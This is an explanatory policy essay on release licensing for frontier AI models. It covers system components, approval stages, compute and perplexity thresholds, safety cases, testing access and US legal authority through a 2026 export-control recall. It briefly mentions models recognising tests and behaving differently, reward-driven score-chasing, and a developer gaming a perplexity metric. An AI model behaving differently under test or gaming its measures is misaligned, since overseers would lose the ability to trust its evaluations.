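# Licensing the release of frontier AI models: what regulators could require of training algorithms, weights, inference and scaffolding

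## The parts of an AI system that a release licence could reach

A release licence for an AI model is permission that a developer must obtain from a public authority before it can legally make the model available. The United States already requires this kind of approval for aircraft designs, new medicines and nuclear reactors. Since 2023 various people have proposed licensing frontier models, the general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, spoke in favour of licensing before the Senate in 2023, and so did Jason Matheny of the research organisation RAND. *Certified Safe* (Salvador, 2024) collects their statements, along with a licensing proposal from Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley.

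Congress has not acted on any of this. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules up to June 2026 by the think tank CSIS, found that the more demanding state bills had failed, while less demanding ones that match what large developers already do had become law. Federal officials test some models before release, but only by agreement with the companies. The strongest federal intervention in that period came on 12 June 2026, when the government used export controls to block non-US citizens from two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. A general release licence is still a proposal in the United States, and it will remain vague until somebody specifies which parts of an AI system its conditions would cover.

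### How a licence differs from other rules

Some laws already passed resemble licensing because they also impose duties before release. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes licensing from disclosure and registration. A disclosure rule requires a company to inform the public, and a registration rule requires it to inform the government. A licensing rule forbids an activity until an agency has reviewed and approved it.

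New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires both disclosure and registration. Under the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the bill that gave the act its final wording, a developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model. No official has to approve the report first. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also include summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments.

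The registration part looks more like a licence. Under *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*, as reproduced by Public.Law, no large developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current statement on file. But the statement lists the company's names, addresses, major owners and contact people. The section doesn't require an official to judge whether the model is safe, and the fine for not filing is $1,000 a day, which is small relative to these companies' revenue. Registration also depends on somebody checking the filings. Guha and colleagues cite a study of registered clinical trials in which almost 55% of the sample broke federal reporting rules, while officials held back from imposing penalties.

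Illinois became the first state to require audits of frontier developers, and each large developer must hire an independent third party every year to examine its compliance (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The duty begins on 1 January 2028 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). Such a duty can stall if there is no standard to audit against. New York City twice delayed enforcing its audit law for hiring software because companies could not tell what the audit had to contain. Even a good annual audit is not a permit, because a model may have been on sale for months before it is audited.

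Liability works through lawsuits after someone has been harmed. *Licensing Frontier AI Development* (Smith, 2024) traces support for licensing to a worry that some harms from advanced AI would be too severe to leave to lawsuits after the fact. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a hybrid in which private bodies, authorised and overseen by the government, certify developers who opt in. Certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over what their customers do with the models. Developers who didn't opt in could still release models, but they would remain exposed to those lawsuits.

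Approval supplements all of these with a veto tied to testing. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) defines approval regulation as a regime in which a firm must run tests and the regulator uses the results to decide whether the firm may go ahead. Because the regulator can refuse, firms test more than they otherwise would and follow the regulator's methods more closely. A drug company also has a reason to behave well with its current product because it wants its next one approved. That incentive might be stronger for AI developers, which release new models far more often than drug companies release drugs.

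A licence can keep newcomers out, because a start-up may be unable to afford a long application that a handful of rich companies can. Guha and colleagues and Smith both raise this objection, which is probably the most serious general one to licensing. It can
apply to a scheme whatever the scheme is called. Pesticide "registration" in the United States, for example, is effectively a licence, because the agency weighs costs and benefits in detail before it approves anything.

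A government could also supervise the company instead of the model. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) recommends this for frontier AI, following the example of insurance and finance, where risky products change too quickly for product-by-product rules. Drug approval, by contrast, applies more to the molecule than to the firm, and the molecule stays the same from the trial to the pharmacy. An AI product is harder to define because it has several parts, which different people make at different times.

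### One model, from code to product

Suppose a company called Northgate decides to build a model called Heron.

Northgate's engineers begin with the **training algorithm**, ordinary code that will adjust the model using data and feedback. In outline, the code feeds Heron a stretch of text, has it predict the next piece, measures the error, and changes each of the model's internal numbers slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this an enormous number of times. In later stages, people or other AI models grade Heron's answers, and the algorithm adjusts the numbers to make high-scoring answers more likely. Any competent programmer with access can read this code but cannot learn from it what the finished model can do.

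The internal numbers are the **weights**, which are learned in training rather than written by hand. Smith describes a new model as starting with completely random values and no abilities, then becoming able to write software or pass a bar exam through training. Each unit of the network multiplies every incoming signal by a weight, adds up the products and passes on a result that depends on the sum. Guha and colleagues put models such as GPT-4 (2023) at trillions of these parameters. Northgate can open the file and see every number, but no one can read the numbers like code. Researchers have methods for interpreting parts of a network, but little consensus on how to measure success. An inspector who wants to know what Heron's weights can do therefore mostly has to run them. The file is also easy to copy, which makes it a likely target for theft.

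Northgate needs an **inference algorithm** to get an answer from the weights. This is again code that its engineers write and can read. For a given prompt, the weights yield a probability for each possible next fragment of text. The inference algorithm picks a fragment, adds it to the text and repeats the process. It also sets how long Heron may reason before answering and how many attempts it may make at a problem. These settings matter to a regulator because the same weights can solve harder problems when given more time or more attempts.

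Northgate places **run-time safeguards** around this. A typical one is a classifier, a smaller model that reads each request and each draft answer and blocks those about, say, making a nerve agent. The safety team writes the rules and trains the classifier, which therefore has its own weights. Heron may also have learned during training to refuse such requests, but that behaviour is part of Heron's weights. The classifier is a separate program, and whoever runs the system can switch it off.

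The last layer is the **scaffolding**, the software that gives the model tools, memory, permissions and repeated steps so that it can act as an agent. Heron proposes an action, such as running a program or sending an email. The scaffolding carries it out and returns the result to Heron, which then proposes the next step. Northgate writes scaffolding for its own products, and a bank that buys access to Heron writes quite different scaffolding for its own. Carpenter and Ezell point out that scaffolding and fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) can both change how risky a system is. The bank might make the decision that matters most for safety without having the expertise or the inside knowledge of Heron to test the result properly.

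*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) lists weights, training algorithms, inference algorithms and scaffolding as the layers that an approval agency's requirements could affect. Run-time safeguards belong most naturally with inference, since both operate while the model is in use.

### Who controls each part after release

Northgate can keep Heron for its own staff. It can offer API access, in which customers use the model over the internet while the weights stay on servers that Northgate controls. Or it can make an open-weight release, publishing the weights for anyone to run and alter.

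| Part | Internal use | API access | Open-weight release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training algorithm | Northgate | Northgate | Northgate, unless it publishes the code as well |
| Weights | Northgate | Northgate | Everyone who has a copy |
| Inference algorithm | Northgate | Northgate, with some settings left to customers | Whoever runs the copy |
| Run-time safeguards | Northgate | Northgate | Whoever runs the copy, and they may leave them out |
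| Scaffolding | Northgate | Northgate for its own products, customers for theirs | Whoever builds on the copy |

Internal use is easy to overlook because it isn't visible from outside. The New York bill defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, and lending it to outside evaluators does not count. If a release licence used the same definition, Northgate could use an unlicensed Heron in its own research indefinitely. To cover this gap, New York requires large developers to send a state office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months.

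Developers bear the most responsibility when they release a model through an API. Northgate can repair a faulty safeguard overnight or cut off a customer, and if an agency withdrew the licence, Northgate could stop the service. But this flexibility also makes licensing harder, as Guha and colleagues point out, because developers constantly update their models, sometimes in ways that change the risk. A regulator has to define when an update is large enough to need a new application.

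An open-weight release permanently ends that control. Smith's example is Meta's Llama models, which anyone can download or modify once they are online. An agency could order Northgate to ship Heron with a classifier, but it could not make people who download the model run the classifier. Northgate also could not recall the copies if testers found a new danger a month later. For this kind of release, nearly everything depends on what the weights can do and what the agency learns about them beforehand.

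### The three points of approval

Mark and Scher consider approval at three points: before training, before the publication of weights, and before API access opens. In an earlier proposal, from January 2024, Smith suggested separate licences for data centres, development and deployment. In Smith's example, Microsoft would hold a licence for the data centre, and OpenAI would need one licence to train a model there and another to offer the model to customers. This scheme covers hardware, which is outside the software parts described above. It also treats deployment as a single stage, whereas Mark and Scher separate open weights from API access.

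The case for requiring a licence before training rests mainly on the risk of theft. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues argued in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) that licensing deployment alone may be inadequate, because someone could steal or leak a model before its developer deployed it. Carpenter and Ezell contrast this with medicine, where a failed drug is shelved and hardly anyone tries to seize it for other uses. An unreleased model can be dangerous if malicious people obtain it once training ends, or even earlier.

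But Heron can't be tested before it is trained. At that stage, an agency could examine little beyond the training algorithm, the security of the data centre and the planned amount of computation. Computation is the easiest of these to observe from outside, since the company that owns the chips can notice a very large training run. New York sets its threshold at 10<sup>26</sup> operations and counts later fine-tuning towards the total. Such a threshold is at best a rough proxy for a model's abilities, since, as Guha and colleagues note, better algorithms can give smaller models abilities that once required large ones.

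Smith mentions that a government could avoid this problem by requiring a licence only for deployment, but making that licence depend on how the developer had trained the model. A release licence could then reach the training algorithm. Northgate would need no permission to start training, but would know that it could lose the right to sell the model if it trained carelessly. The licence would help prevent a theft halfway through training only if the threat of refusal made Northgate guard its servers better.

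At the two later gates, the agency has a finished model. Before API access opens, it can test the whole package, including safeguards, and can approve a limited launch that it widens later. Before the weights are published, it has to consider what someone hostile could do with fine-tuning and their own scaffolding, and it can't revisit its decision after publication. The agency could reasonably approve Heron for API access but refuse it for open release. The application procedure and the choice of who runs the tests differ little between the gates.

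### Three questions for any requirement

Guha and colleagues ask whether compliance would materially reduce the harm at a feasible cost, and any licence condition should meet that test, whichever part of the system it covers and whenever it applies. Their example was bioweapons, where they doubted that the chatbots of 2023 offered much beyond Wikipedia. That comparison is now out of date. According to CSIS, Mythos reportedly found thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own in April 2026. The test still applies, because a strict rule can target the wrong thing.

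An agency must also be able to check compliance. An inspector can use access logs and a visit to verify compliance with a rule that no single employee may copy Heron's weights. Requiring that the weights contain no knowledge useful to a poisoner sounds better but is much harder to verify, because no one can tell what the weights contain by reading them, and tests can miss some of it.

The requirement also has to be lawful. In the United States, Congress must have given the agency authority to impose it, and it must comply with the First Amendment, which protects speech and, to some uncertain extent, computer code. Mark and Scher think that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. If they are right, the government may find the algorithms the hardest part to regulate, even though they are the easiest part for an inspector to read.

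## How an approval procedure works

*Certified Safe* contains an early and fairly detailed plan for approving frontier models, adapted from how the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves aircraft designs. Under that plan, Northgate would apply before it started training Heron. It would describe the model, give a timetable, estimate how Heron's abilities would grow during training, and show that its safety and security measures were in place. If the regulator granted a training authorisation, Northgate would train Heron under monitoring. Meanwhile, the regulator would list the requirements Heron had to meet before release, and Northgate would plan an experiment for each one.

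After training, Northgate would run the experiments and the regulator would check the results. A model that passed would receive a deployment card stating how Northgate may offer it and how to keep it safe afterwards. Most of these steps depend on something regulators don't yet have, starting with a good rule for who has to apply.

### Who must apply

The usual filter is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, defends it as a stand-in for a model's abilities, which would be more direct to regulate but often become known too late. A developer knows roughly how much compute it will use before training begins. In 2024 only a few companies could afford a run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, which had become the common threshold.

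Better algorithms have since undermined that figure. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed on 4 December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year had taken fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Since June Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> for large developers. It expects the lower figure to cover more of its own models than of most rivals', because it believes it trains more efficiently.

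An agency could require an application for any model that exceeds a given score on a capability test, such as a test of finding software vulnerabilities. Capability is the right thing to target, but this threshold would not protect a training run in progress, and it would give developers who would rather not apply a reason not to test thoroughly.

Company size is the easiest measure to verify, since accountants already report revenue, and New York uses it to decide who carries the heavier duties under its act. A threshold based on size also spares start-ups. But size is a poor guide to danger, because a small company with an efficient algorithm could train a dangerous model, and many of the models that large companies train are harmless.

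An agency could use these measures in sequence. Crossing a low compute threshold would trigger a notice and a short set of tests, and the results would determine whether the developer needed to make a full application. Size could then affect the fee and the paperwork, without exempting anyone whose model did badly on the tests.

### Perplexity as a threshold

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested a different yardstick in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman took it up on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people.

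Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. Suppose Heron predicts three fragments of a passage, one at a time, and gives the correct ones probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The product of these probabilities is 1/64, and their geometric mean is the cube root of that, 1/4. The perplexity is the inverse of the mean, 4. On average, Heron was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely fragments. A better model that gave each correct fragment a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2.

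Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called log-perplexity or loss. If a model assigns probabilities *p*<sub>1</sub> to *p*<sub>N</sub> to the correct answers for *N* fragments, its loss is −(ln *p*<sub>1</sub> + … + ln *p*<sub>N</sub>)/*N*. The loss is about 1.39 for the first model and 0.69 for the second.

OpenAI puts the loss on its internal code at about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for the model that began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. If these figures use natural logarithms, as is customary, the typical probability given to the correct fragment rose from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% for the mathematics model. Small differences in loss can evidently accompany very large differences in ability. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of around 0.68 to 0.70, but does not know which ones.

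Pachocki proposes a voluntary agreement, not a licence. Developers would promise not to cross a common limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a set milestone. His example is a successor to today's method of monitoring a model's written reasoning. But the proposal doesn't specify the milestone, explain how to measure it or name anyone to verify it, according to *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (International Business Times Australia, 2026), which cites Reuters.

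An agency could still use the measure to decide who must apply. Unlike compute, it reflects gains from better algorithms. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, a post by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes a researcher at the testing organisation METR who, speaking personally, preferred the measure to compute for roughly this reason.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026). He calls loss an excellent research tool but finds three drawbacks to basing a limit on it. The most serious is that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which graded answers shape the model. OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 all had a loss of about 0.90, but they scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on a general index of capability, according to the figures in IT之家's *Anthropic 回应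 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss, 0.876, but scored 137, below both o1 and o3. A perplexity limit could therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 and let through the stronger o3.

Kaplan also expects developers to game the number once it becomes a target. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a model that never writes the letter Z, and so assigns zero probability to any fragment containing one. The product in the calculation above is then zero and the perplexity infinite, however capable the model is otherwise. An auditor would notice that trick at once, but might have to read the training code and data to find a subtler one.

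The remaining objection is that a cap on this one measure would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to chase scores or pursue unintended aims. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) summarises Anthropic's position that developers could also spend the waiting time finding better ways to train. Larsen and colleagues also worry about this build-up of unused progress, since a thief, or a company that broke the agreement, could use all of it at once. They still favour the proposal because they think it would gain time and that developers could amend a flawed standard later.

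Kaplan's objections to using perplexity are weaker against a licensing threshold than against a cap. If perplexity wrongly flags GPT-4.5, the result is an unnecessary review. If it misses o3, a capability test can catch the model. Perplexity would fail as the only trigger, and Kaplan prefers a mixture that includes benchmarks run after all training has finished and outside auditors stationed at the company.

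### The application and its safety case

Northgate's application would centre on a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that Heron is acceptably safe for a stated use. Nuclear plant operators already have to write safety cases. For a planned training run, Belfield expects the document to cover the model's likely capabilities and risks, the security of the developer's systems, and plans for testing.

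Suppose Northgate claims that offering Heron through an API will not make it materially easier to produce a nerve agent. It could argue that Heron can't help, and support this with a trial in which chemists using Heron did no better than chemists using a search engine. Or it could admit that Heron can help and argue that the classifier blocks such requests. The second argument needs much more evidence. Northgate would have to show that skilled attackers failed to get past the classifier, that its staff can close a newly found hole quickly, and that nobody is likely to steal the weights and run them without the classifier. A careful applicant would also state what finding would overturn its argument.

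Setting out the argument like this helps a reviewer find its weakest step. But the applicant writes the argument, and a clever applicant can write a persuasive case for almost anything. Larsen and colleagues consider a promise to produce a viable safety case easier to game than a numerical limit on perplexity.

*Certified Safe* deals with this by having the regulator write the requirements and the applicant propose the experiments. It also acknowledges that nobody has yet produced a complete list of requirements for a frontier model, or reliable experiments to show that a model meets each one. Mark and Scher would have developers make the case before development begins. Northgate would then have to rewrite much of its case once Heron existed.

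### Testing and the decision

Northgate knows Heron best and has the most to gain from a good result. Belfield expects independent bodies, including government AI safety institutes, to gradually take over testing from companies, with structured access to the model and perhaps to its weights. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, already examines some models by agreement. How much access an evaluator needs depends on what the agency wants to find out.

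| What the agency wants to know | What the evaluator needs |
|---|---|
| Whether the product resists misuse | The product as customers will get it, with accounts that Northgate won't block for suspicious requests |
| What a thief could do with the weights | Heron without its run-time safeguards, and the ability to fine-tune it |
| Whether Northgate has hidden an ability or gamed a measure | Training code, training data, and enough compute to try to draw the ability out |
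| Whether Heron behaves differently under test | Heron's written reasoning, and records of its behaviour in training and real use |

The last of these is becoming harder to establish. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* accepts that nobody can test a model in every situation it might meet, and that a model may recognise a test and change its behaviour. In one OpenAI study, models that often reason about how someone is evaluating them heeded warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, the opposite of what one would expect. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in real use. Such tests may therefore be quite good for ranking models but much worse for estimating how often a given model will misbehave, which a regulator needs to know when deciding on a licence.

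The agency's officials would then decide. Belfield suggests that, besides approving or refusing, they could ask for more tests, stronger safeguards, or further training on different data.

The statute also has to specify what happens if the regulator doesn't decide in time. In 1938 Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) 60 days to block an unsafe drug, and in 1962 it extended this to 180 days, according to *Certified Safe*. An understaffed agency will let dangerous models through if a missed deadline counts as approval, and will hold up harmless ones if it counts as refusal. A new AI regulator would probably be understaffed for years.

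### Conditions, suspension and revocation

An approval would normally come with conditions. Heron's deployment card might allow API access but not open weights, limit the number of customers in the first month, require Northgate to report serious incidents, and define which updates need a new application. Mark and Scher would borrow accident prevention from nuclear regulation. Their examples are air-gapping (keeping a system disconnected from outside networks) and measures to stop anyone from copying the weights out.

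The agency also needs grounds for revoking an approval. The obvious ones are false information in the application, a breach of the approval's conditions, and new evidence of danger. The last is the most awkward, because Northgate may have done nothing wrong.

A company that holds a licence generally has a stronger legal claim to notice and a hearing than an applicant does, so Mark and Scher advise regulators to define exactly what a developer is entitled to and when that entitlement begins. If the statute allowed it, the agency could suspend Northgate's licence in an emergency and hear its objections soon afterwards.

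A suspension can be partial. By the time a problem appears, a hospital or a bank may depend on Heron, so the agency might do better to stop new sign-ups, disable one tool, or order Northgate to return to an earlier version than to shut Heron down entirely. Northgate's own use of Heron would be harder to police, and *Certified Safe* lists unsanctioned internal deployment among the main enforcement problems.

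### Lessons from drugs, aircraft and reactors

The main feature that AI licensing could borrow from the FDA is its staged procedure. A company first studies a drug's dosing and toxicity, then runs several phases of trials involving thousands of patients, and then submits all its results to a review team, which has 6 to 10 months to decide. Monitoring continues after approval. Northgate could similarly extend access to Heron from its own staff to vetted testers, then to a few thousand customers, then to the public, with a decision at each step.

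Staging should catch mistakes that turn up in ordinary use. It is much less useful against deliberate misuse, because a malicious customer can behave well during the trial and wait for the full release. A model, unlike a drug, might also detect that it is in a trial and behave differently. Once Northgate has published Heron's weights, the regulator has no further stages to control.

The FAA approves an aircraft's design and its production separately. It issues a type certificate for the design of the aircraft and its parts after ground and flight tests on prototypes, and a production certificate that lets the manufacturer build duplicates. A direct equivalent of the production certificate would be of little use for AI, since duplicating Heron means copying a file. But an adapted version could be useful if it required a cloud company that hosts Heron to show that it runs the approved weights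 with the approved safeguards.

The design certificate is harder to transfer to AI. Engineers know what loads a wing must bear, but nobody can list everything that people will ask of a general-purpose model. The aviation industry also learned much of what it knows from crashes; Mark and Scher note that the FAA was created in response to a mid-air collision over the Grand Canyon in 1956. According to *Certified Safe*, as of 2024 American commercial aviation had had only two deaths since 2010. A new AI regulator is unlikely to match that record in its first decade.

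The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) traditionally issues a construction permit and later an operating licence, though it also offers a route that combines them. The two steps correspond to approval before training and approval before release. The first step involves the regulator before the company has spent its money and developed a strong interest in approval.

But reactor designers can calculate much of a plant's behaviour in advance, and Northgate can't do this for Heron. A reactor also can't run until someone loads the fuel, which gives inspectors a natural point to intervene. A half-trained model already works, so Northgate's engineers would be running early versions of Heron long before they applied for anything like an operating licence.

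### The dispute over licensing

Supporters of licensing begin their case with irreversible harm. In 1937 an American company sold a liquid form of the drug sulfanilamide after checking its flavour, appearance and fragrance, but not whether it was poisonous. *Certified Safe* recounts that more than 100 people died before the FDA had retrieved the remaining stock. Nobody could retrieve published model weights the way inspectors retrieved those bottles.

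The second argument is that a developer collects most of the reward from a successful model while the public carries most of the risk, and that stopping to test puts a developer at a disadvantage against its competitors. *Certified Safe* cites reporting that OpenAI pressed its safety team to rush tests to meet a launch date. Pachocki's proposal is some evidence for this argument, because its common limits would also bind OpenAI's rivals.

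Daniel Castro, who opposes licensing, replies in *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety* that cooperation already works, and that the major developers have generally not objected to government testing. He would rather see Congress give CAISI more money and fix the insecure software that makes AI-assisted hacking so profitable. Both ideas seem good, but neither gives anyone the power to stop a release when the tests go badly, which is the purpose of licensing.

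Castro's main objection to approval is delay. AI developers measure their cycles in months, while the FAA takes five to nine years to review the safety of a new aircraft. Even a review of six to ten months, like the FDA's, would be long for AI. Mark and Scher, who are sympathetic to approval, concede that administrative procedure may be too slow. A short statutory deadline would speed up reviews but make them shallower.

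Castro adds that foreign developers would carry on anyway. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* disputes the usual conclusion that the United States would then lose its lead. It puts Chinese AI 6 to 7 months behind, and estimates that the gap would be 13 to 14 months if Chinese developers couldn't learn from American models and methods. If American companies kept building but held each release back for six months, Chinese companies would wait six months longer for models to learn from, so the gap might hardly change. This is a reasonable answer about the lead, but it doesn't address Castro's other point, that criminals could download a foreign open-weight model instead. Against them, an American licence might give only some months to repair vulnerable systems.

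Favouritism is probably the objection that supporters of licensing should worry about most. Castro asks what would have happened in the dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War if the government could easily have held up all of Anthropic's commercial releases. Published criteria, written reasons and quick access to a court would reduce the danger, but an agency with discretion can always delay approval by asking another question. But the government restricted two Anthropic models in June 2026 without any licensing law, so developers already face official discretion, and a well-drafted statute might narrow it.

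Another objection is that licensing favours incumbents. Belfield answers that compliance would cost little compared with a frontier training run, which only very rich companies can afford. That was a strong reply in 2024, but Belfield also wrote that the case for regulating by compute would be much weaker if algorithms improved significantly, and McCandlish's figures suggest that they have. As capable models become cheaper to train, the licence becomes a larger part of a newcomer's costs. An agency could waive fees for small applicants and lend them its own testers. Exempting their models altogether would let capable models go unreviewed, which is why company size is such a poor threshold.

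The immaturity of the tests is also an argument against licensing, though a weaker one than it may seem. The FDA began approving drugs in 1938, before the science of drug testing was mature, and gained the power to require clinical trials for safety and effectiveness only in 1962. Still, a toxicity test that existed in 1937 would have caught the poisonous sulfanilamide, and no comparable test can establish that a model will behave well in situations nobody has tried. An agency could more easily justify starting with dangers it can measure directly, such as a model's ability to break into a well-defended network, and leaving broader judgements about a model's intentions until the tests for them improve.

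## What US agencies can do under existing law

No US agency has a general power to approve AI models before release. To put Northgate through the procedure described above, an agency would have to find that power in an existing statute and then defend its reading of the statute in court.

### Why the power has to come from Congress

Federal agencies have only the powers Congress gives them. They often apply old statutes to new problems, and two recent Supreme Court decisions have made this harder.

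*West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) concerned an Environmental Protection Agency plan to cut carbon emissions by shifting electricity generation from coal towards gas, wind and solar power. The agency relied on its authority to set limits based on the "best system of emission reduction" for power plants. The Court held that this phrase was too general to authorise the plan. Under the major questions doctrine, an agency that claims a power of vast economic and political significance must point to clear authorisation from Congress. The Court also weighed against the agency that it had rarely used the provision before and that Congress had repeatedly declined to pass a similar programme.

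The same doctrine would probably be an obstacle to a general release licence for AI, because frontier models reach hundreds of millions of people and Congress has had licensing proposals before it since 2023 without adopting any. But the doctrine has no exact threshold, so an agency could argue that a narrow rule, such as one limited to models that can break into well-defended networks, doesn't raise a major question.

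In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court overturned *Chevron*, a 1984 precedent under which judges accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. Judges now decide for themselves what the statute means, though they may still give weight to an agency's expertise, and Congress can still expressly leave a matter to an agency's discretion. So if the Commerce Department argued that Northgate "exports" Heron whenever somebody in Toronto types a question into it, a judge would no longer have to accept that reading just because it was reasonable.

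### Statutes an agency might try

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president put government orders ahead of private ones, allocate materials and services for national defence, and collect information from companies. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used the Act to require developers of very large models to report their training plans and test results. President Trump rescinded that order in January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

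A duty to report is much weaker than a duty to obtain permission. The best argument for requiring permission probably starts from the president's power to allocate services and facilities, because the president may attach conditions when using it. An agency might try to allocate data-centre capacity only to developers whose models passed a safety test. But Congress wrote the act to make industry produce things the military needs. That makes it an awkward basis for stopping Northgate from selling a chatbot, and after *West Virginia* a court would probably want clearer authorization from Congress.

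The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses CAISI, has the relevant expertise but almost no power to compel anyone. Its statute allows it to do research, develop measurements and help write voluntary standards. CAISI could design an excellent test for Heron but couldn't require Northgate to submit the model for testing. Under earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, NIST received access to major new models before and after their release. The Congressional Research Service points out that those agreements didn't include every frontier developer or provide for public transparency about the tests.

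The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977 allows the president to declare an emergency over a foreign threat and then block transactions in which foreigners have an interest. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, finds that this power reaches further than export control in some respects. For example, the Treasury already uses it to restrict certain cloud-based services to Russia. But Congress has barred the president from using it to control "informational materials", which arguably include a model and its answers. The power also requires a foreign interest in the transaction, so it doesn't cover a hospital in Ohio buying access to Heron from an American company. And in February 2026, in *Learning Resources v. Trump*, the Supreme Court held that the act's power to regulate imports did not include a power to impose tariffs, so agencies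 should not expect courts to read the act's general terms broadly.

Export-control law is the most promising source of authority because it already works through licences. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides which goods, software and technology need a licence to leave the country. BIS can also impose a licence requirement on a single company, immediately and without public notice, by sending it an "is-informed" letter. The department has regularly used these letters to restrict sales of semiconductors and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026).

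Still, the statute covers exports, not releases. It does not clearly let BIS stop Northgate from selling Heron to American citizens in the United States. But in June 2026 the Commerce Department used it to cut off everyone's access to two models, ten days after the president signed an order disclaiming any licensing scheme.

### The order of 2 June 2026

On 2 June, two months after Anthropic announced the hacking abilities of its Mythos model, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). Much of the order concerns defending government networks, but its third section set up a review of new models. It gave officials from the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency 60 days to develop a classified benchmark to measure what a model can do in cyberattacks. The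 director of the NSA decides which models score high enough to count as "covered frontier models".

A developer that joins the scheme can ask whether a model it is building is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access to the model for up to 30 days and help officials choose "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, to receive it early. The order sets confidentiality, security and intellectual property requirements for the government's access. The 30 days come before release to the trusted partners, not before public release as press reports often say, so the public may have to wait longer. The order sets no standard that a model must pass and gives the government no power to block a release.

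The order also says that its section on frontier models does not authorise any mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This only limits how officials may interpret that section, and another section leaves agencies' existing legal powers intact, so developers could still need permission under other laws. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that the statement doesn't address export controls, and that any model with enough hacking ability to be covered by the order would be a strong candidate for them.

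The Congressional Research Service warns that, under the voluntary design, a developer may decline to take part, the criteria may be too narrow, and 30 days may be too short to find the important risks. The order also came with no new money, and collecting sensitive details of the best models in federal systems gives spies an attractive target.

In August a White House official announced that the framework was complete. According to The Next Web, the benchmarks and the coverage threshold are classified, and the White House is withholding the rest even though it is unclassified. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) reported that the large companies at a White House meeting agreed to the arrangement, while smaller developers complained about the secrecy. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported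 that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September.

There is a decent case for keeping the benchmark secret, since developers could otherwise train their models to do well or badly on it. The case for hiding the procedure is much weaker. Northgate can't tell from public documents whether Heron is likely to be covered, how long a review will take, or what happens if the government dislikes the result.

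### The recall of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They shared the same underlying model but had different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable had strong safeguards and was for the general public. Mythos had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of trusted organisations could use it, for defensive cybersecurity.

On 12 June, Anthropic received an is-informed letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) carries Bloomberg's account of the text. The letter required Anthropic to get an individual licence before transferring either model to any foreign destination or to any "foreign person", wherever that person was. The term covers people who are neither US citizens nor lawful permanent residents, so it included some of Anthropic's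 own staff. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties but didn't explain why the restrictions were necessary.

Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so within hours it disabled both models for everyone. The letter did not prohibit domestic sales to citizens, but its rule about foreigners had the effect of a worldwide recall because of how Anthropic ran its service. If Northgate had already verified the nationality of Heron's users, it could have kept serving Americans after such a letter, and the government would have had much less leverage.

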